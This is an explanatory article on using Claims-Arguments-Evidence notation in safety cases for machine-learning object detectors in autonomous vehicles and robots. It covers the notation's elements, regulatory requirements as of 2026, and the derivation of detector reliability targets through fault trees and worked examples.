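# Claims, arguments and evidence notation in safety cases for machine-learning perception in autonomous vehicles and robots

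## What a perception safety case is and how the notation works

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write one before a system goes into service, and a regulator or independent assessor reads it and decides whether to believe it. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the idea to British rules on major accident hazards in the chemical industry. British law also requires safety cases for nuclear power. Since about 2020, they have become normal practice among developers of self-driving vehicles.

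Perception is the part of a vehicle or robot that turns sensor data into a description of what is nearby. Its central component is usually an object detector, a neural network that has learned from labelled images. A perception safety case is the portion of the whole machine's safety case that deals with this component. The word "safety" is a little loose here. As Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, safety belongs to the whole system. A detector cannot hit anyone by itself, so the perception portion has to establish that the detector is reliable, meaning that it makes errors that affect safety rarely enough for the rest of the machine to stay safe.

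Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is a notation for writing safety cases, and the London safety consultancy Adelard has done much of the work on it. Adelard's Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote CAE templates for autonomous systems on behalf of Dstl, the British defence laboratory. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) built on those templates and added numerical claims about how often a learned component fails.

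### What a detector outputs, and why nobody can specify it in full

A detector takes a camera image and returns a list. Each entry has a class, such as "pedestrian" or "bicycle", a bounding box (the rectangle of pixels the object should fill) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The vehicle's software throws away entries whose score falls below a threshold an engineer has chosen. A tracker then joins the boxes from successive images into a track, so the planning software receives one track of a pedestrian crossing from the left for two seconds instead of sixty separate boxes.

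Any of these outputs can be wrong while the others are right. A pedestrian can be boxed accurately but classified as a lamp post, or classified correctly with the box a metre off. The track can also break when the pedestrian passes behind a parked van. Boxes with a confidence score of 0.9 are not guaranteed to be correct nine times in ten, even though the score looks like a probability. Lowering the threshold means the system misses fewer people but brakes for shadows more often.

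With conventional safety software, an engineer specifies what the program must do for every input, such as how much braking force to apply for a given pedal pressure and wheel speed, and then checks that it does so. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for detecting pedestrians. It would have to pick out, from all the possible arrangements of millions of pixel values, the ones that show a person, including a person behind an umbrella or in a carnival costume. The 2021 templates of Bloomfield and colleagues give this as a reason for using machine learning instead of programming a rule.

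This seriously limits verification. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the formal methods then available for neural networks. Some use a mathematical solver to check the network against a specification, which perception lacks. Others prove a weaker property called pointwise robustness, which means that no small change to the pixels of one particular image changes its label. That proof needs no definition of a pedestrian, but somebody has to make a fairly arbitrary choice about how large a change to allow, and the proof covers only the images selected for checking, not the new ones the camera will meet in use. It also doesn't show that the original label was right. Dong and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that answers "dog" to every image, which is perfectly robust and useless. By 2020 the Adelard team had concluded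 that some vision algorithms may be intrinsically unverifiable against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, though they were more hopeful about other learned components, such as planners.

In 2019 and 2020 the same team found no validated standard for learned components that a developer could follow instead. According to the 2019 article, driving many kilometres and counting the accidents is also unlikely to succeed by itself, especially when attacks are considered.

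The developer therefore has only partial evidence: test results, records of how the team gathered the images, and reviews of the training process. Some of it comes from conventional software checks. The 2019 team ran static analysis, which inspects program code without executing it, on YOLO, a widely used open-source detector. They found memory leaks and missing checks that could let the program load wrong but plausible weights into the network. Ordinary verification works on faults like these, and the findings belong in the safety case too. The developer uses the case to explain how all this evidence combines to support the safety claim. The specification is still missing, but the case records the human judgement used in its place so that another engineer can challenge it.

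### The elements of the notation

A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system, such as "the detector recognises pedestrians in daylight". A sub-claim supports a claim above it, and an assumption is a claim that the writer asserts without support. The top claim is usually something like "the system is adequately safe", which is too vague to test, so the levels below replace it step by step with claims that evidence can support or refute.

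In CAE, an argument is a single reasoning step that links a claim to the sub-claims or evidence beneath it. In ordinary English, the whole case would be called an argument. Each step has its own node in the diagram, so the writer has to state the reasoning that connects two claims instead of just drawing a line between them.

Evidence is a factual record, such as a test report, that directly supports a claim at the bottom of the structure. Under the 2021 templates, that claim should state only an agreed fact, and the writer should argue any inference from it higher up. A report that lists 40 missed pedestrians out of 10,000 directly supports "the detector missed 40 of the 10,000 pedestrians in this test", but not "the detector is reliable". A case that joins the report to the second claim with a single line leaves out most of the argument needed to support it.

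A side-claim justifies the step from a set of sub-claims to the claim they support. Suppose a writer splits "the detector recognises pedestrians" into sub-claims about people who are standing, walking and running. Those sub-claims could all be true and the main claim still false, because the detector might miss someone who has fallen over in the road. The side-claim for this split would be "every pedestrian is standing, walking or running", which is obviously false once written down. Side-claims are useful mainly because they make the writer state the assumption behind a step. Bloomfield and colleagues say that they often leave side-claims out of their outlines for brevity, but that a real case would have to detail and justify them, so published CAE diagrams are simpler than a usable case would be.

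A sub-case is a part of the safety case that the writer argues in a separate module and refers to from elsewhere. The node that refers to it repeats the module's claim. The top level of the template by Dong and colleagues refers to eight sub-cases, and the paper develops one in full, on the reliability of the learned components. A writer can also name a sub-case and leave it empty for now, provided the diagram marks it as undeveloped.

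A context node records the setting in which a claim applies, such as the software version, camera, roads and permitted weather. Dong and colleagues' CAE diagrams use a general-purpose node labelled "other" for this. Context determines what a claim means but does not support it. "The detector recognises pedestrians" means something very different in a warehouse at walking pace than on a motorway at night. Adelard's extended version of the notation adds a node for defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, argument or piece of evidence.

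### The five CAE blocks

CAE limits writers to five kinds of step, called blocks, and sets rules for how nodes may connect, because people otherwise draw almost any step between two claims. The figures in the examples are invented.

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts. "The detector recognises pedestrians" becomes one claim about daylight and another about night, with a side-claim that the two cover every hour of use.
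- Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. "The detector in the vehicle performs well" becomes "the copy on the test bench performs well". The side-claim is that the change of camera and processor makes no difference.
- Concretion gives a vague term a precise definition. "Recognises pedestrians in good time" becomes "puts a correctly labelled box on each pedestrian within half a second of the pedestrian coming into view".
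- Calculation or proof derives the claim from other values. If the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 4 in 1,000 by night, and 90% of encounters happen by day, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.0013. The side-claim is that the 90% figure holds in service.
- Evidence incorporation attaches a record to the claim that it directly supports. "The detector missed 13 of 10,000 pedestrians in the June test" sits on the report of the June test.

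Substitution has a simple definition, but justifying one can take a large share of the safety engineering. Dong and colleagues use it for the first step of their template, replacing "the system is acceptably safe" with "the system satisfies all its safety requirements". The side-claim has to explain why a system that meets those requirements is safe enough, and it needs its own sub-case arguing that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid.

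The restriction also helps to separate deductive reasoning, where true premises guarantee the conclusion, from inductive reasoning, where they only make it more likely. In the calculation above, the overall rate follows by arithmetic if both miss rates and the 90% figure are right, so any doubt is about the inputs and the side-claim, which a reviewer can check. Dong and colleagues note that an inductive step needs additional analysis to make sure the remaining risk has been dealt with.

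In 2019, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that learned components might need argument steps of their own, beyond the five blocks. Both of the 2021 templates kept the original five, which is mild evidence that the blocks are enough to structure arguments about machine learning, but not that anyone can make the resulting side-claims true.

### A small fragment

Here is a complete fragment in text form, again with an invented detector. Indentation shows what supports or qualifies what.

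```
Claim C1: The detector found at least 99% of the pedestrians in test set T.
  Context X1: Test set T is 20,000 street images; the detector is version 3.1.
  Argument A1: Decomposition by lighting.
    Side-claim SC1: Every image in T is a daylight image or a night image.
    Sub-claim C2: The detector found at least 99% of the pedestrians
                  in the daylight images.
      Argument A2: Evidence incorporation.
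        Evidence E1: Report of the daylight test run.
    Sub-claim C3: The detector found at least 99% of the pedestrians
                  in the night images.
      Argument A3: Evidence incorporation.
        Evidence E2: Report of the night test run.
```

If C2, C3 and SC1 are all true, then C1 must be true, since a detector that finds 99% in each group finds 99% overall. If SC1 is false, perhaps because 600 dusk images were left out of both test runs, C1 no longer follows, however good the results in the two reports are. SC1 is also a claim, so it needs support, for instance from the records of whoever sorted the images.

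C1 describes only a set of stored images. To get from C1 to "the detector will find at least 99% of the pedestrians it meets on the road", the writer has to add a substitution step above C1, with a side-claim that the images in T resemble what the camera will capture in service. Almost all of the difficulty lies in establishing that side-claim. The notation doesn't make this easier, but it gives the side-claim a visible place in the argument, so a reviewer will notice if it is missing.

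### Where the notation comes from, and its relatives

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described everyday arguments as a claim, the facts offered for it and a "warrant" that justifies the move from the facts to the claim. The argument node in CAE is Toulmin's warrant, as the 2020 report by Bloomfield and colleagues explains, and their 2019 article also names the jurist John Henry Wigmore as an ancestor. Researchers derived the five blocks by reviewing real safety cases and keeping the kinds of step that engineers took repeatedly. An international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, supports the basic concepts and sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of an assurance case, the general term for a case about any property, such as safety or security.

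CAE has a better-known rival, the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s and is common in the car industry. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), from the software standards body Object Management Group, is primarily a data format that lets software tools store and exchange cases, whatever notation the engineers used.

| Role | CAE | GSN | SACM |
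|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that can be true or false | Claim (ellipse) | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| Reasoning step | Argument (rounded box) | Strategy (parallelogram) | ArgumentReasoning, on an AssertedInference link |
| Reason the step is sound | Side-claim | Justification (oval with a J) | Claim about the link |
| Factual record | Evidence (rectangle) | Solution (circle) | ArtifactReference |
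| Setting | Context or "other" node | Context (rounded box) | AssertedContext link |
| Part argued elsewhere | Sub-case | Away goal or module | Cited claim in another package |

The equivalences are approximate, and the difference in the third row matters most. A GSN justification is a note explaining why the writer chose a step and has no supporting argument beneath it, whereas a CAE side-claim is a full claim that needs its own support and can turn out to be false. This favours CAE for a learned detector, because much of the doubt concerns statements like "the test images resemble the road". A careful GSN author can do the same by writing the justification as a goal and supporting it, so the choice of notation should not determine the quality of a case.

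A diagram in any of these notations can also be worthless. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft criticised GSN charts that were yards long and had become an end in themselves. He also warned that starting from a top goal can lead the writer to assume that the aircraft is safe and then collect reasons. CAE's notation does not prevent this either. The 2021 Adelard templates include long written walkthroughs for roughly this reason, on the view that a safety case is far more than its diagram.

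### Who asks for a safety case in late 2026

The biggest recent change came on 24 June 2026, when the United Nations forum for vehicle standards voted for the first global rules on fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety-case approach. A manufacturer must show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it does so through an audited management system and a documented safety case made up of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. CAE uses these terms, and a GSN case has the same parts under other names.

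The rules exist in two legal forms. UN Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it, and they will recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member states on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months, around the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. The parallel global technical regulation is a non-binding template for countries outside that system, including the United States, China and Canada. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety regulator, lists "a valid Safety Case" among the draft's requirements. It also explains that each country then starts its own process for adopting the text into national law, and may decline with written reasons. As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule for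 automated driving in force. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that China is writing mandatory national standards on top of the global text.

The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, call for manufacturer documentation demonstrating that the system poses no unreasonable safety risks to occupants or other road users. This documentation is in substance a safety case. In May 2026, Inside Global Tech expected the EU to add the UN regulation to these rules shortly after the forum's June vote. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes authorisation depend on a vehicle's ability to drive itself safely and legally, and leaves much of the detail to regulations. The British specification PAS 1881 already envisages structured safety cases.

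Of the industry standards, UL 4600 (first published in 2020) covers safety cases most fully, since they are its whole subject. It works largely by prompting engineers to consider things they may have overlooked. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, also requires a safety case, but as a compilation of documents from the development process. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, argue that a compilation is no longer enough for automated driving, because someone still has to explain why the documents show that the system is safe. ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, applies most directly to the detector, and its Clause 8 gives guidance on developing a structured argument for the AI system across its whole life.

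Robots that don't drive on roads face far fewer safety-case requirements. Going by the categories in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), UN Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, so it doesn't cover a small machine that delivers parcels along footpaths. British defence is an exception, having long used safety cases divided into several parts. The Adelard templates assume that setting and were written with a driverless transport vehicle and a surveillance drone in mind.

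## Deriving a reliability target for the detector from the safety of the whole system

A detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 might be good enough for a small robot moving at walking pace but far too unreliable for a bus. The acceptable miss rate depends on how often the machine meets people, what else would stop it in time and how badly a collision would hurt someone, so the detector's test results alone can't show whether it is reliable enough. The developer therefore starts from the safety of the whole machine and works down to a limit on the detector's errors.

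Dong and colleagues write this limit as P_req, the required bound on the probability of misclassification per input (pmi). The pmi is the chance that the detector misclassifies the next image it receives in normal use. A developer who follows their template needs its whole upper half to justify a value for P_req.

### From "acceptably safe" to a claim about one component

The template's first step replaces "acceptably safe" (TLC1) with "satisfies all its safety requirements" (TLC2), and the side-claim TLSC1 justifies this replacement. Dong and colleagues take the supporting argument, that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid, from the 2021 templates by Bloomfield and colleagues. Requirements are well-defined if somebody can check them, and complete if they cover every hazard the team has identified and the relevant laws and standards. If they are also valid, a machine that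 meets them poses a tolerable risk, which the developer has reduced as far as is reasonably practicable.

A set of requirements can have one of these properties and lack another. A 6 km/h speed limit for a delivery robot is well-defined, but the set is incomplete if no requirement covers the robot rolling off a kerb. Validity is probably the hardest to establish, since it depends on guesses about people. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a developer who assumes that pedestrians always use the crossings, and warn that the public may tolerate less risk from an autonomous machine than from a conventional one.

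The template then splits TLC2 by time, into the requirements at deployment and later in service, and by type, into qualitative and quantitative requirements. "The robot records every emergency stop" is qualitative, while a maximum collision rate is quantitative. To divide the quantitative requirements among the components, Dong and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident. The side-claim for this split, TLSC2, is that the fault-tree study is adequate. In outline:

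```
TLC1: The system is acceptably safe.
  Argument: Substitution.
    Side-claim TLSC1: A system that satisfies requirements R is safe enough.
      Sub-case: R is well-defined, complete and valid.
    TLC2: The system satisfies all its safety requirements R.
      Argument: Decomposition by time and by type of requirement.
        Sub-claim: The system satisfies its quantitative requirements.
          Argument: Decomposition across components.
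            Side-claim TLSC2: The fault-tree study is adequate.
            Sub-claim: The learned component fails rarely enough.
            Sub-claims: The other components fail rarely enough.
```

Dong and colleagues name a sub-case for TLSC2 but do not develop it beyond an example. This is a large omission because, if the tree leaves out a way the accident can happen, the limit on the detector will be too loose, and a test showing that the detector meets the limit won't reveal the mistake.

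Engineers also don't usually assign a failure probability to software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that in civil aviation they do this only for hardware. For software they rely on a strict development process to find and correct errors, and the process is stricter where a failure would do more harm. With a neural network, some errors will remain however careful the process. A trained network always gives the same output for the same image, so the errors themselves are not random. But the images arrive unpredictably, so errors still occur at some rate, and P_req is a limit on that rate. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) takes a similar approach to cars. It allows perception to fall short of its requirements sometimes, as long as engineers have captured the shortfall in "safety performance variables" and then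 check these statistically.

### From a hazard study to a fault tree

The procedure begins with a list of properties that the machine should have. Dong and colleagues tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects offshore equipment and then docks. The vehicle must recognise every object on its inspection list, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from each asset (such as a pipeline or gas tank) and dock reliably.

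A team of experts then carries out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that chemical engineers developed in the 1970s. The team divides the system into nodes, which are functions or flows of data, and considers how each could depart from what the designers intended. It does this by combining each attribute of a node with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". For a pipe in a chemical plant, "less" combined with "flow" would suggest a leak or a blocked valve. The team records each departure's causes, consequences and possible remedies. Some remedies are new properties that the machine must have, which the team then has to study as well.

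For the underwater vehicle, the important entry concerns the data that pass from the object detector to the path-planning software. It applies the guide word "wrong value" to the data value attribute. The cause is misclassification, and the consequences include erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to assets and a collision. The team listed three mitigations: acoustic guidance, staying as far away as possible when the detector is uncertain, and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects. The third is where a requirement on the detector first appears.

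Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) describe the hazard study of this vehicle more fully in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They argue that a whole-system HAZOP is too coarse for a learned component because it can identify misclassification as a cause but can't explain why it happens. The reasons may lie in how people collected and labelled the images. They added levels of analysis for the development process and the inside of the network, and redefined some of the guide words. For example, "less", which had meant too little water, now means too little data. At the development level they found hazards such as labelling mistakes and deliberate contamination of the training images. These findings can help a team build a better detector, but they don't change how good it has to be, which depends on what the rest of the vehicle does with its output.

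A HAZOP table doesn't convert directly into a fault tree, because one deviation can have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore first write out event chains, each running from a cause to a consequence. Their example starts with the vehicle misclassifying an asset and leads through three intermediate events to the vehicle failing to keep a safe distance. For instance, a vehicle that mistakes a gas tank for a floating ball may get too close to it.

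Each chain becomes a path through the tree. The consequence goes at the top, as the top event, and the causes go at the bottom, as basic events. Logic gates join the levels:

- An OR gate applies when any one of the events below it is enough. Its probability is at most the sum of theirs.
- An AND gate applies when all of them have to happen. For two events A and B, the probability is P(A) × P(B given A). If the events are independent, this is just P(A) × P(B).

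Engineers can calculate the probability of the top event from known probabilities of the basic events, or they can set a tolerable probability for the top event and allocate a share of it to each basic event. More than one allocation is possible, because the team can let the detector fail more often if it makes another component more reliable. Dong and colleagues recommend using what-if calculations and sensitivity analysis to find the most practical split, and expect that the team may have to retrain the detector several times to keep its failure probability within its share.

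All of this depends on the team's imagination and experience. A fault tree has no branch for a hazard nobody thought of, which amounts to giving that hazard a probability of zero.

### Choosing the number at the top

The fault tree converts a tolerable accident rate into a limit on the detector, but it doesn't supply the tolerable rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) takes several principles for setting that rate from ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken. Dong and colleagues list much the same principles.

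British safety law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so a developer must keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. The advantage is that the requirement tightens as technology improves, so developers can't stop at an old target once better detectors are cheap. But ALARP doesn't set a numerical target by itself, and a machine could still be dangerous after its developer had done everything practicable. ALARP therefore needs an upper limit on risk, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues also ask for the risk to be tolerable.

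French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Dong and colleagues call this principle "globally at least equivalent" and mention a similar rule for medical devices in the United States. Where a comparable system has a long accident record, matching its safety is probably the easiest target to defend, since the public already tolerates that level of risk. However, many learned components do jobs that no machine has done before, so there is nothing to compare them with.

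Under the principle of minimum endogenous mortality, a new system must not add significantly to the risk of death for the part of the population with the lowest rate of natural deaths. The principle doesn't require an earlier system for comparison, and mortality statistics are good. However, the resulting targets tend to be very strict. To convert a yearly risk of death into collisions per hour, the team also has to estimate how long people spend near the machine and what fraction of collisions would be fatal.

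The last option is to compare the machine with the people who do the job now. Dong and colleagues think this is the most promising approach for many autonomous systems, and the UN rules of June 2026 apply it to driverless vehicles. It is a natural standard for a machine that replaces a person, and the necessary data exist for road traffic. It does not settle how much better than a human the machine should be. Researchers on self-driving cars have considered targets from equal safety to a hundredfold improvement.

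ISO 21448 includes an example of such a comparison, which Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct. The system is automatic emergency braking, and the hazard is that it brakes for something that isn't there and the car behind runs into it. Dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions gives the average distance between such collisions for human drivers. The system must average at least that distance between false brakings. Adjusting this target involves judgement. One factor adds a safety margin, and another allows for collisions that followed justified braking by a human. The target is also stricter than it needs to be in one respect, because it treats every false braking as a collision, and most don't cause one.

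For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues propose the average performance of human divers and remote operators as the standard. They report that data on this performance are lacking and urge manufacturers and operators to collect some. As a result, the study gives no tolerable probability for losing a safe distance and never sets a numerical P_req. In the detailed argument about the detector, P_req is only a symbol, "derived from higher level safety analysis". Qi and colleagues also omit the number in their hazard tables, where one mitigation reads "classifier reliability for critical objects >X" and X has no value. Dong and colleagues therefore demonstrate the procedure as far as the fault tree, but not the allocation, so they can estimate the detector's reliability but have no target to compare the estimate with.

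Pai uses actual numbers for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. Loss of the warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots are also looking out for the signs, and aviation guidance allows a minor failure with a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier fault tree had allocated 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to the system missing a sign because the detector missed it. An aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, so halving this gives a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. This target is fairly lenient, and it would be much stricter if no pilot were watching.

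The detector gets 12 images of each sign before it is too late to stop, and the system confirms the sign once enough of them contain a detection. To complete the derivation, Pai has to work out how many detections are enough and how often the network may miss the sign in a single image. According to Pai, current aviation guidance does not explain how to do this.

### Linking errors in single images to crashes

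In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap in safety cases for cars. They cite, for example, the Adelard templates, which include sample claims that a vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The templates do not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

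Their solution is a safety-case template of their own, in GSN notation. The top claim sets a limit on the probability that a perception error causes a crash in any given frame, and the rest of the argument treats this limit as a risk budget. They divide the budget among hazardous misperception patterns, each of which consists of a driving situation and the sequences of errors that could cause a crash in it. For each pattern:

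crash probability = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the situation occurs. The misperception rate is how often the dangerous sequence of errors occurs in that situation, and the crash rate is how often the sequence then leads to a crash. Part of the budget is reserved for crashes that fit none of the patterns. To size this part, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from an American catalogue of pre-crash situations that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6%. That would be reasonable only if automated vehicles crashed in the same situations as human drivers.

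In one worked example, a car has stopped ahead and a lidar-based detector fails to see it. At the speed limit of 40 km/h, the worst case is a 0.48-second interruption in braking, or five frames at ten frames per second. The tracker also keeps tracking a car for nine frames after the detector loses it, so the detector has to miss the car in at least 14 frames before a crash is possible. The approach to the stopped car lasts at most 55 frames.

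On recorded street scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of crowded ones. Salay and colleagues raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0% to allow for sampling error. They then used the binomial distribution, which treats each frame as an independent trial, to find the chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames. This chance was 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones, or about 1 × 10⁻⁴ after weighting by how common crowds are. They multiplied this by an exposure of 0.0022, which assumes a stopped car at every junction, and a crash rate of 1 to get 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

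This figure is a probability per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, it amounts to about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 126 hours of driving. That rate is an upper limit based on pessimistic assumptions, not a prediction, but it is still too high to put a car on the road. Almost nine-tenths of it comes from the crowded scenes, for which there were only 67 test frames. The detector did slightly better in those frames than in the ordinary ones, so the limit is high mainly because of the allowance for a small sample. More test images of crowds might reduce it considerably without any change to the detector.

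An engineer can use either this method or a fault tree to set requirements or to estimate risk. The fault tree is better at combining components. It can account for a second sensor or an emergency stop, whereas the template by Salay and colleagues assumes by default that everything except the perception component works as designed. But a basic event such as "misclassification" has no duration, and missing a car in one frame is very different from missing it in 14. The misperception patterns include the duration and the driving situation, and exclude errors that can't hurt anyone. A developer could sensibly use the fault tree to decide how often perception may fail, and the patterns to decide what counts as a failure.

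The binomial step assumes that misses in different frames are independent, a weakness that Salay and colleagues acknowledge. A detector that misses an unusual-looking car in one frame will probably miss it in all of them. If one car in 1,000 is like this, the chance of missing a car in at least 14 frames is about 1 in 1,000 from these cars alone, ten times the calculated figure, however well the detector handles the others. Assuming independence can cause an even larger error in a fault tree, as an example with a robot shows.

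### A delivery robot

Suppose a university wants a robot to carry parcels around its campus, and the robot must detect pedestrians. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

The safety team decides it can tolerate one collision with a pedestrian per million hours of operation, or 1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This number would need its own justification under TLSC1. For example, the team might compare the robot with human bicycle couriers, if there were data on how often they hit people. The robot encounters 20 pedestrians an hour, so the tolerable probability of a collision is 1 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 20 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per encounter.

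If perception fails, two things can still prevent the collision. The robot has a separate proximity stop, a ring of ultrasonic sensors that cuts the power to the wheels when something gets too close, and this fails once in 1,000 demands. The pedestrian may also step aside, but fails to do so one time in ten. A collision therefore requires three failures, which the fault tree joins with an AND gate. If all three are independent and *p* is the probability that perception fails in an encounter, then:

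*p* × 0.001 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁸, so *p* = 5 × 10⁻⁴

Perception may fail in one encounter out of 2,000, which is 10,000 times the tolerable collision rate. The entire difference depends on the proximity stop or the pedestrian preventing a collision when perception fails. Much of the case for accepting this detector therefore concerns how reliably they do so.

Perception can fail through classification, localisation, timing or tracking, so an OR gate joins the four. The team allocates 2 × 10⁻⁴ to classification and 1 × 10⁻⁴ to each of the others, for a total of 5 × 10⁻⁴. No formula sets these shares, but the team might give classification the largest because it expects classification to be the hardest to get right. Adding the figures is safe even if the failures tend to occur together, because any overlap makes the true total smaller.

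P_req for the robot is thus 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one misclassification in 5,000 encounters. Dong and colleagues count one input per object, the first image in which the object is large enough to recognise, so the limit per encounter can also serve as the limit per input.

### When the safeguards fail together

The calculation assumes that the proximity stop is just as likely to work when the detector has failed as at any other time. This assumption may not hold. A small child in a dark, padded coat may be hard for the camera to recognise and may also reflect little ultrasound. Heavy rain could affect both kinds of sensor, and a fault in a shared power supply could disable them together.

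Suppose that the proximity stop fails in 10% of the cases where the detector fails. The probability that belongs in the AND gate is then 0.1 instead of 0.001:

*p* × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁸, so *p* = 5 × 10⁻⁶

| Per encounter | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable collisions | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Proximity stop fails, given that perception has failed | 0.001 | 0.1 |
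| Pedestrian fails to step aside | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Perception may fail | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Classification share (P_req) | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Localisation, timing and tracking, each | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The detector now has to be 100 times more reliable, although the detector and the tolerable collision rate are the same. If the team built the robot to the looser target and the shared failures were real, it would hit someone about once every 10,000 hours instead of once every million hours.

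The team needs the proximity stop's failure rate for pedestrians whom the detector has already missed. The supplier might have measured the rate of one in 1,000 correctly using ordinary obstacles, but the missed pedestrians may be far from ordinary. The one-in-ten figure for stepping aside has the same problem, because someone who has collapsed on the path is both harder to recognise and unable to move. This would reduce the allowance further.

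The argument about shared failures belongs under TLSC2. To support it, the team needs to know how often the proximity stop works in encounters where the detector has failed. If the detector fails once in 2,000 encounters, few of these will occur in normal operation, so the team will have to stage them, using the kinds of pedestrian and weather present when the detector failed during testing.

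## Splitting the detection claim and justifying each split

Once the team has a value for P_req, it must argue that the detector's errors stay within that limit. No single test can support a claim as broad as "the detector is good enough", so the team splits it into smaller claims. If these leave out a kind of failure, the team can prove all of them and still deploy a dangerous detector.

### The template, node by node

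Dong and colleagues break the claim down in two steps. In outline, with shortened wording:

```
LLC1: The object detection is safe enough.
  Argument: Substitution, over all safety-related properties.
    Side-claim LLSC1: The list of properties is complete.
      Sub-case SubC10: Property-based requirements analysis.
    Sub-case SubC9: The other properties hold (undeveloped).
    LLC2: The object detection is reliable.
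      Argument: Decomposition by function.
        LLC3: It classifies each object correctly at birth.
        Localisation: It puts an accurate box on the object (undeveloped).
        Timing: It does so soon enough after birth (undeveloped).
        Tracking: It then follows the object reliably (undeveloped).
```

The first step replaces "safe enough" with a list of properties the detector should have. The side-claim LLSC1 is that the list contains every property that matters, and the sub-case SubC10 supports it. Dong and colleagues suggest writing the list with the property-based requirements approach, in which engineers state each requirement as a property of some object in the system, using structured language or a formal notation. An invented example is "the delay between a pedestrian's appearance and the first correct box is at most 0.3 seconds". This makes requirements precise but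 doesn't help the team find properties nobody thought of, so supporting LLSC1 also requires another source of properties, such as the hazard study.

The template develops only reliability (LLC2) and puts the other properties in SubC9. Dong and colleagues call this step a substitution, but it also divides the list into two branches, and a property can be left out of both. Robustness is a likely one to be missed. Dong and colleagues treat it as part of reliability, whereas *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, has separate performance and robustness requirements. A team that kept robustness out of its reliability claim, following SMIRK, but took its list of "other properties" from Dong and colleagues could easily omit robustness from both branches.

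The second step splits reliability by function, starting from an object's birth, which is the first frame in which it appears large enough that the detector should recognise it. At birth, the detector should classify the object correctly, put an accurate box on it, and do both promptly. From then on, tracking should be reliable enough for the rest of the machine to make safe decisions. The text has only three labels, LLC3 to LLC5, for these four claims and ties only LLC3 to a particular function, classification, so it is safer to refer to the other three claims by name.

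Dong and colleagues suggest defining birth by a minimum number of pixels. Suppose a pedestrian covers 200 pixels at 30 metres and 5,000 pixels at 6 metres, and the machine needs 8 metres to stop. If the team sets the threshold at 5,000 pixels, the detector can satisfy all four claims while the machine hits people, because none of the claims applies until the pedestrian is 6 metres away, when it is too late to stop. The case therefore needs a side-claim that birth comes early enough for the machine to react.

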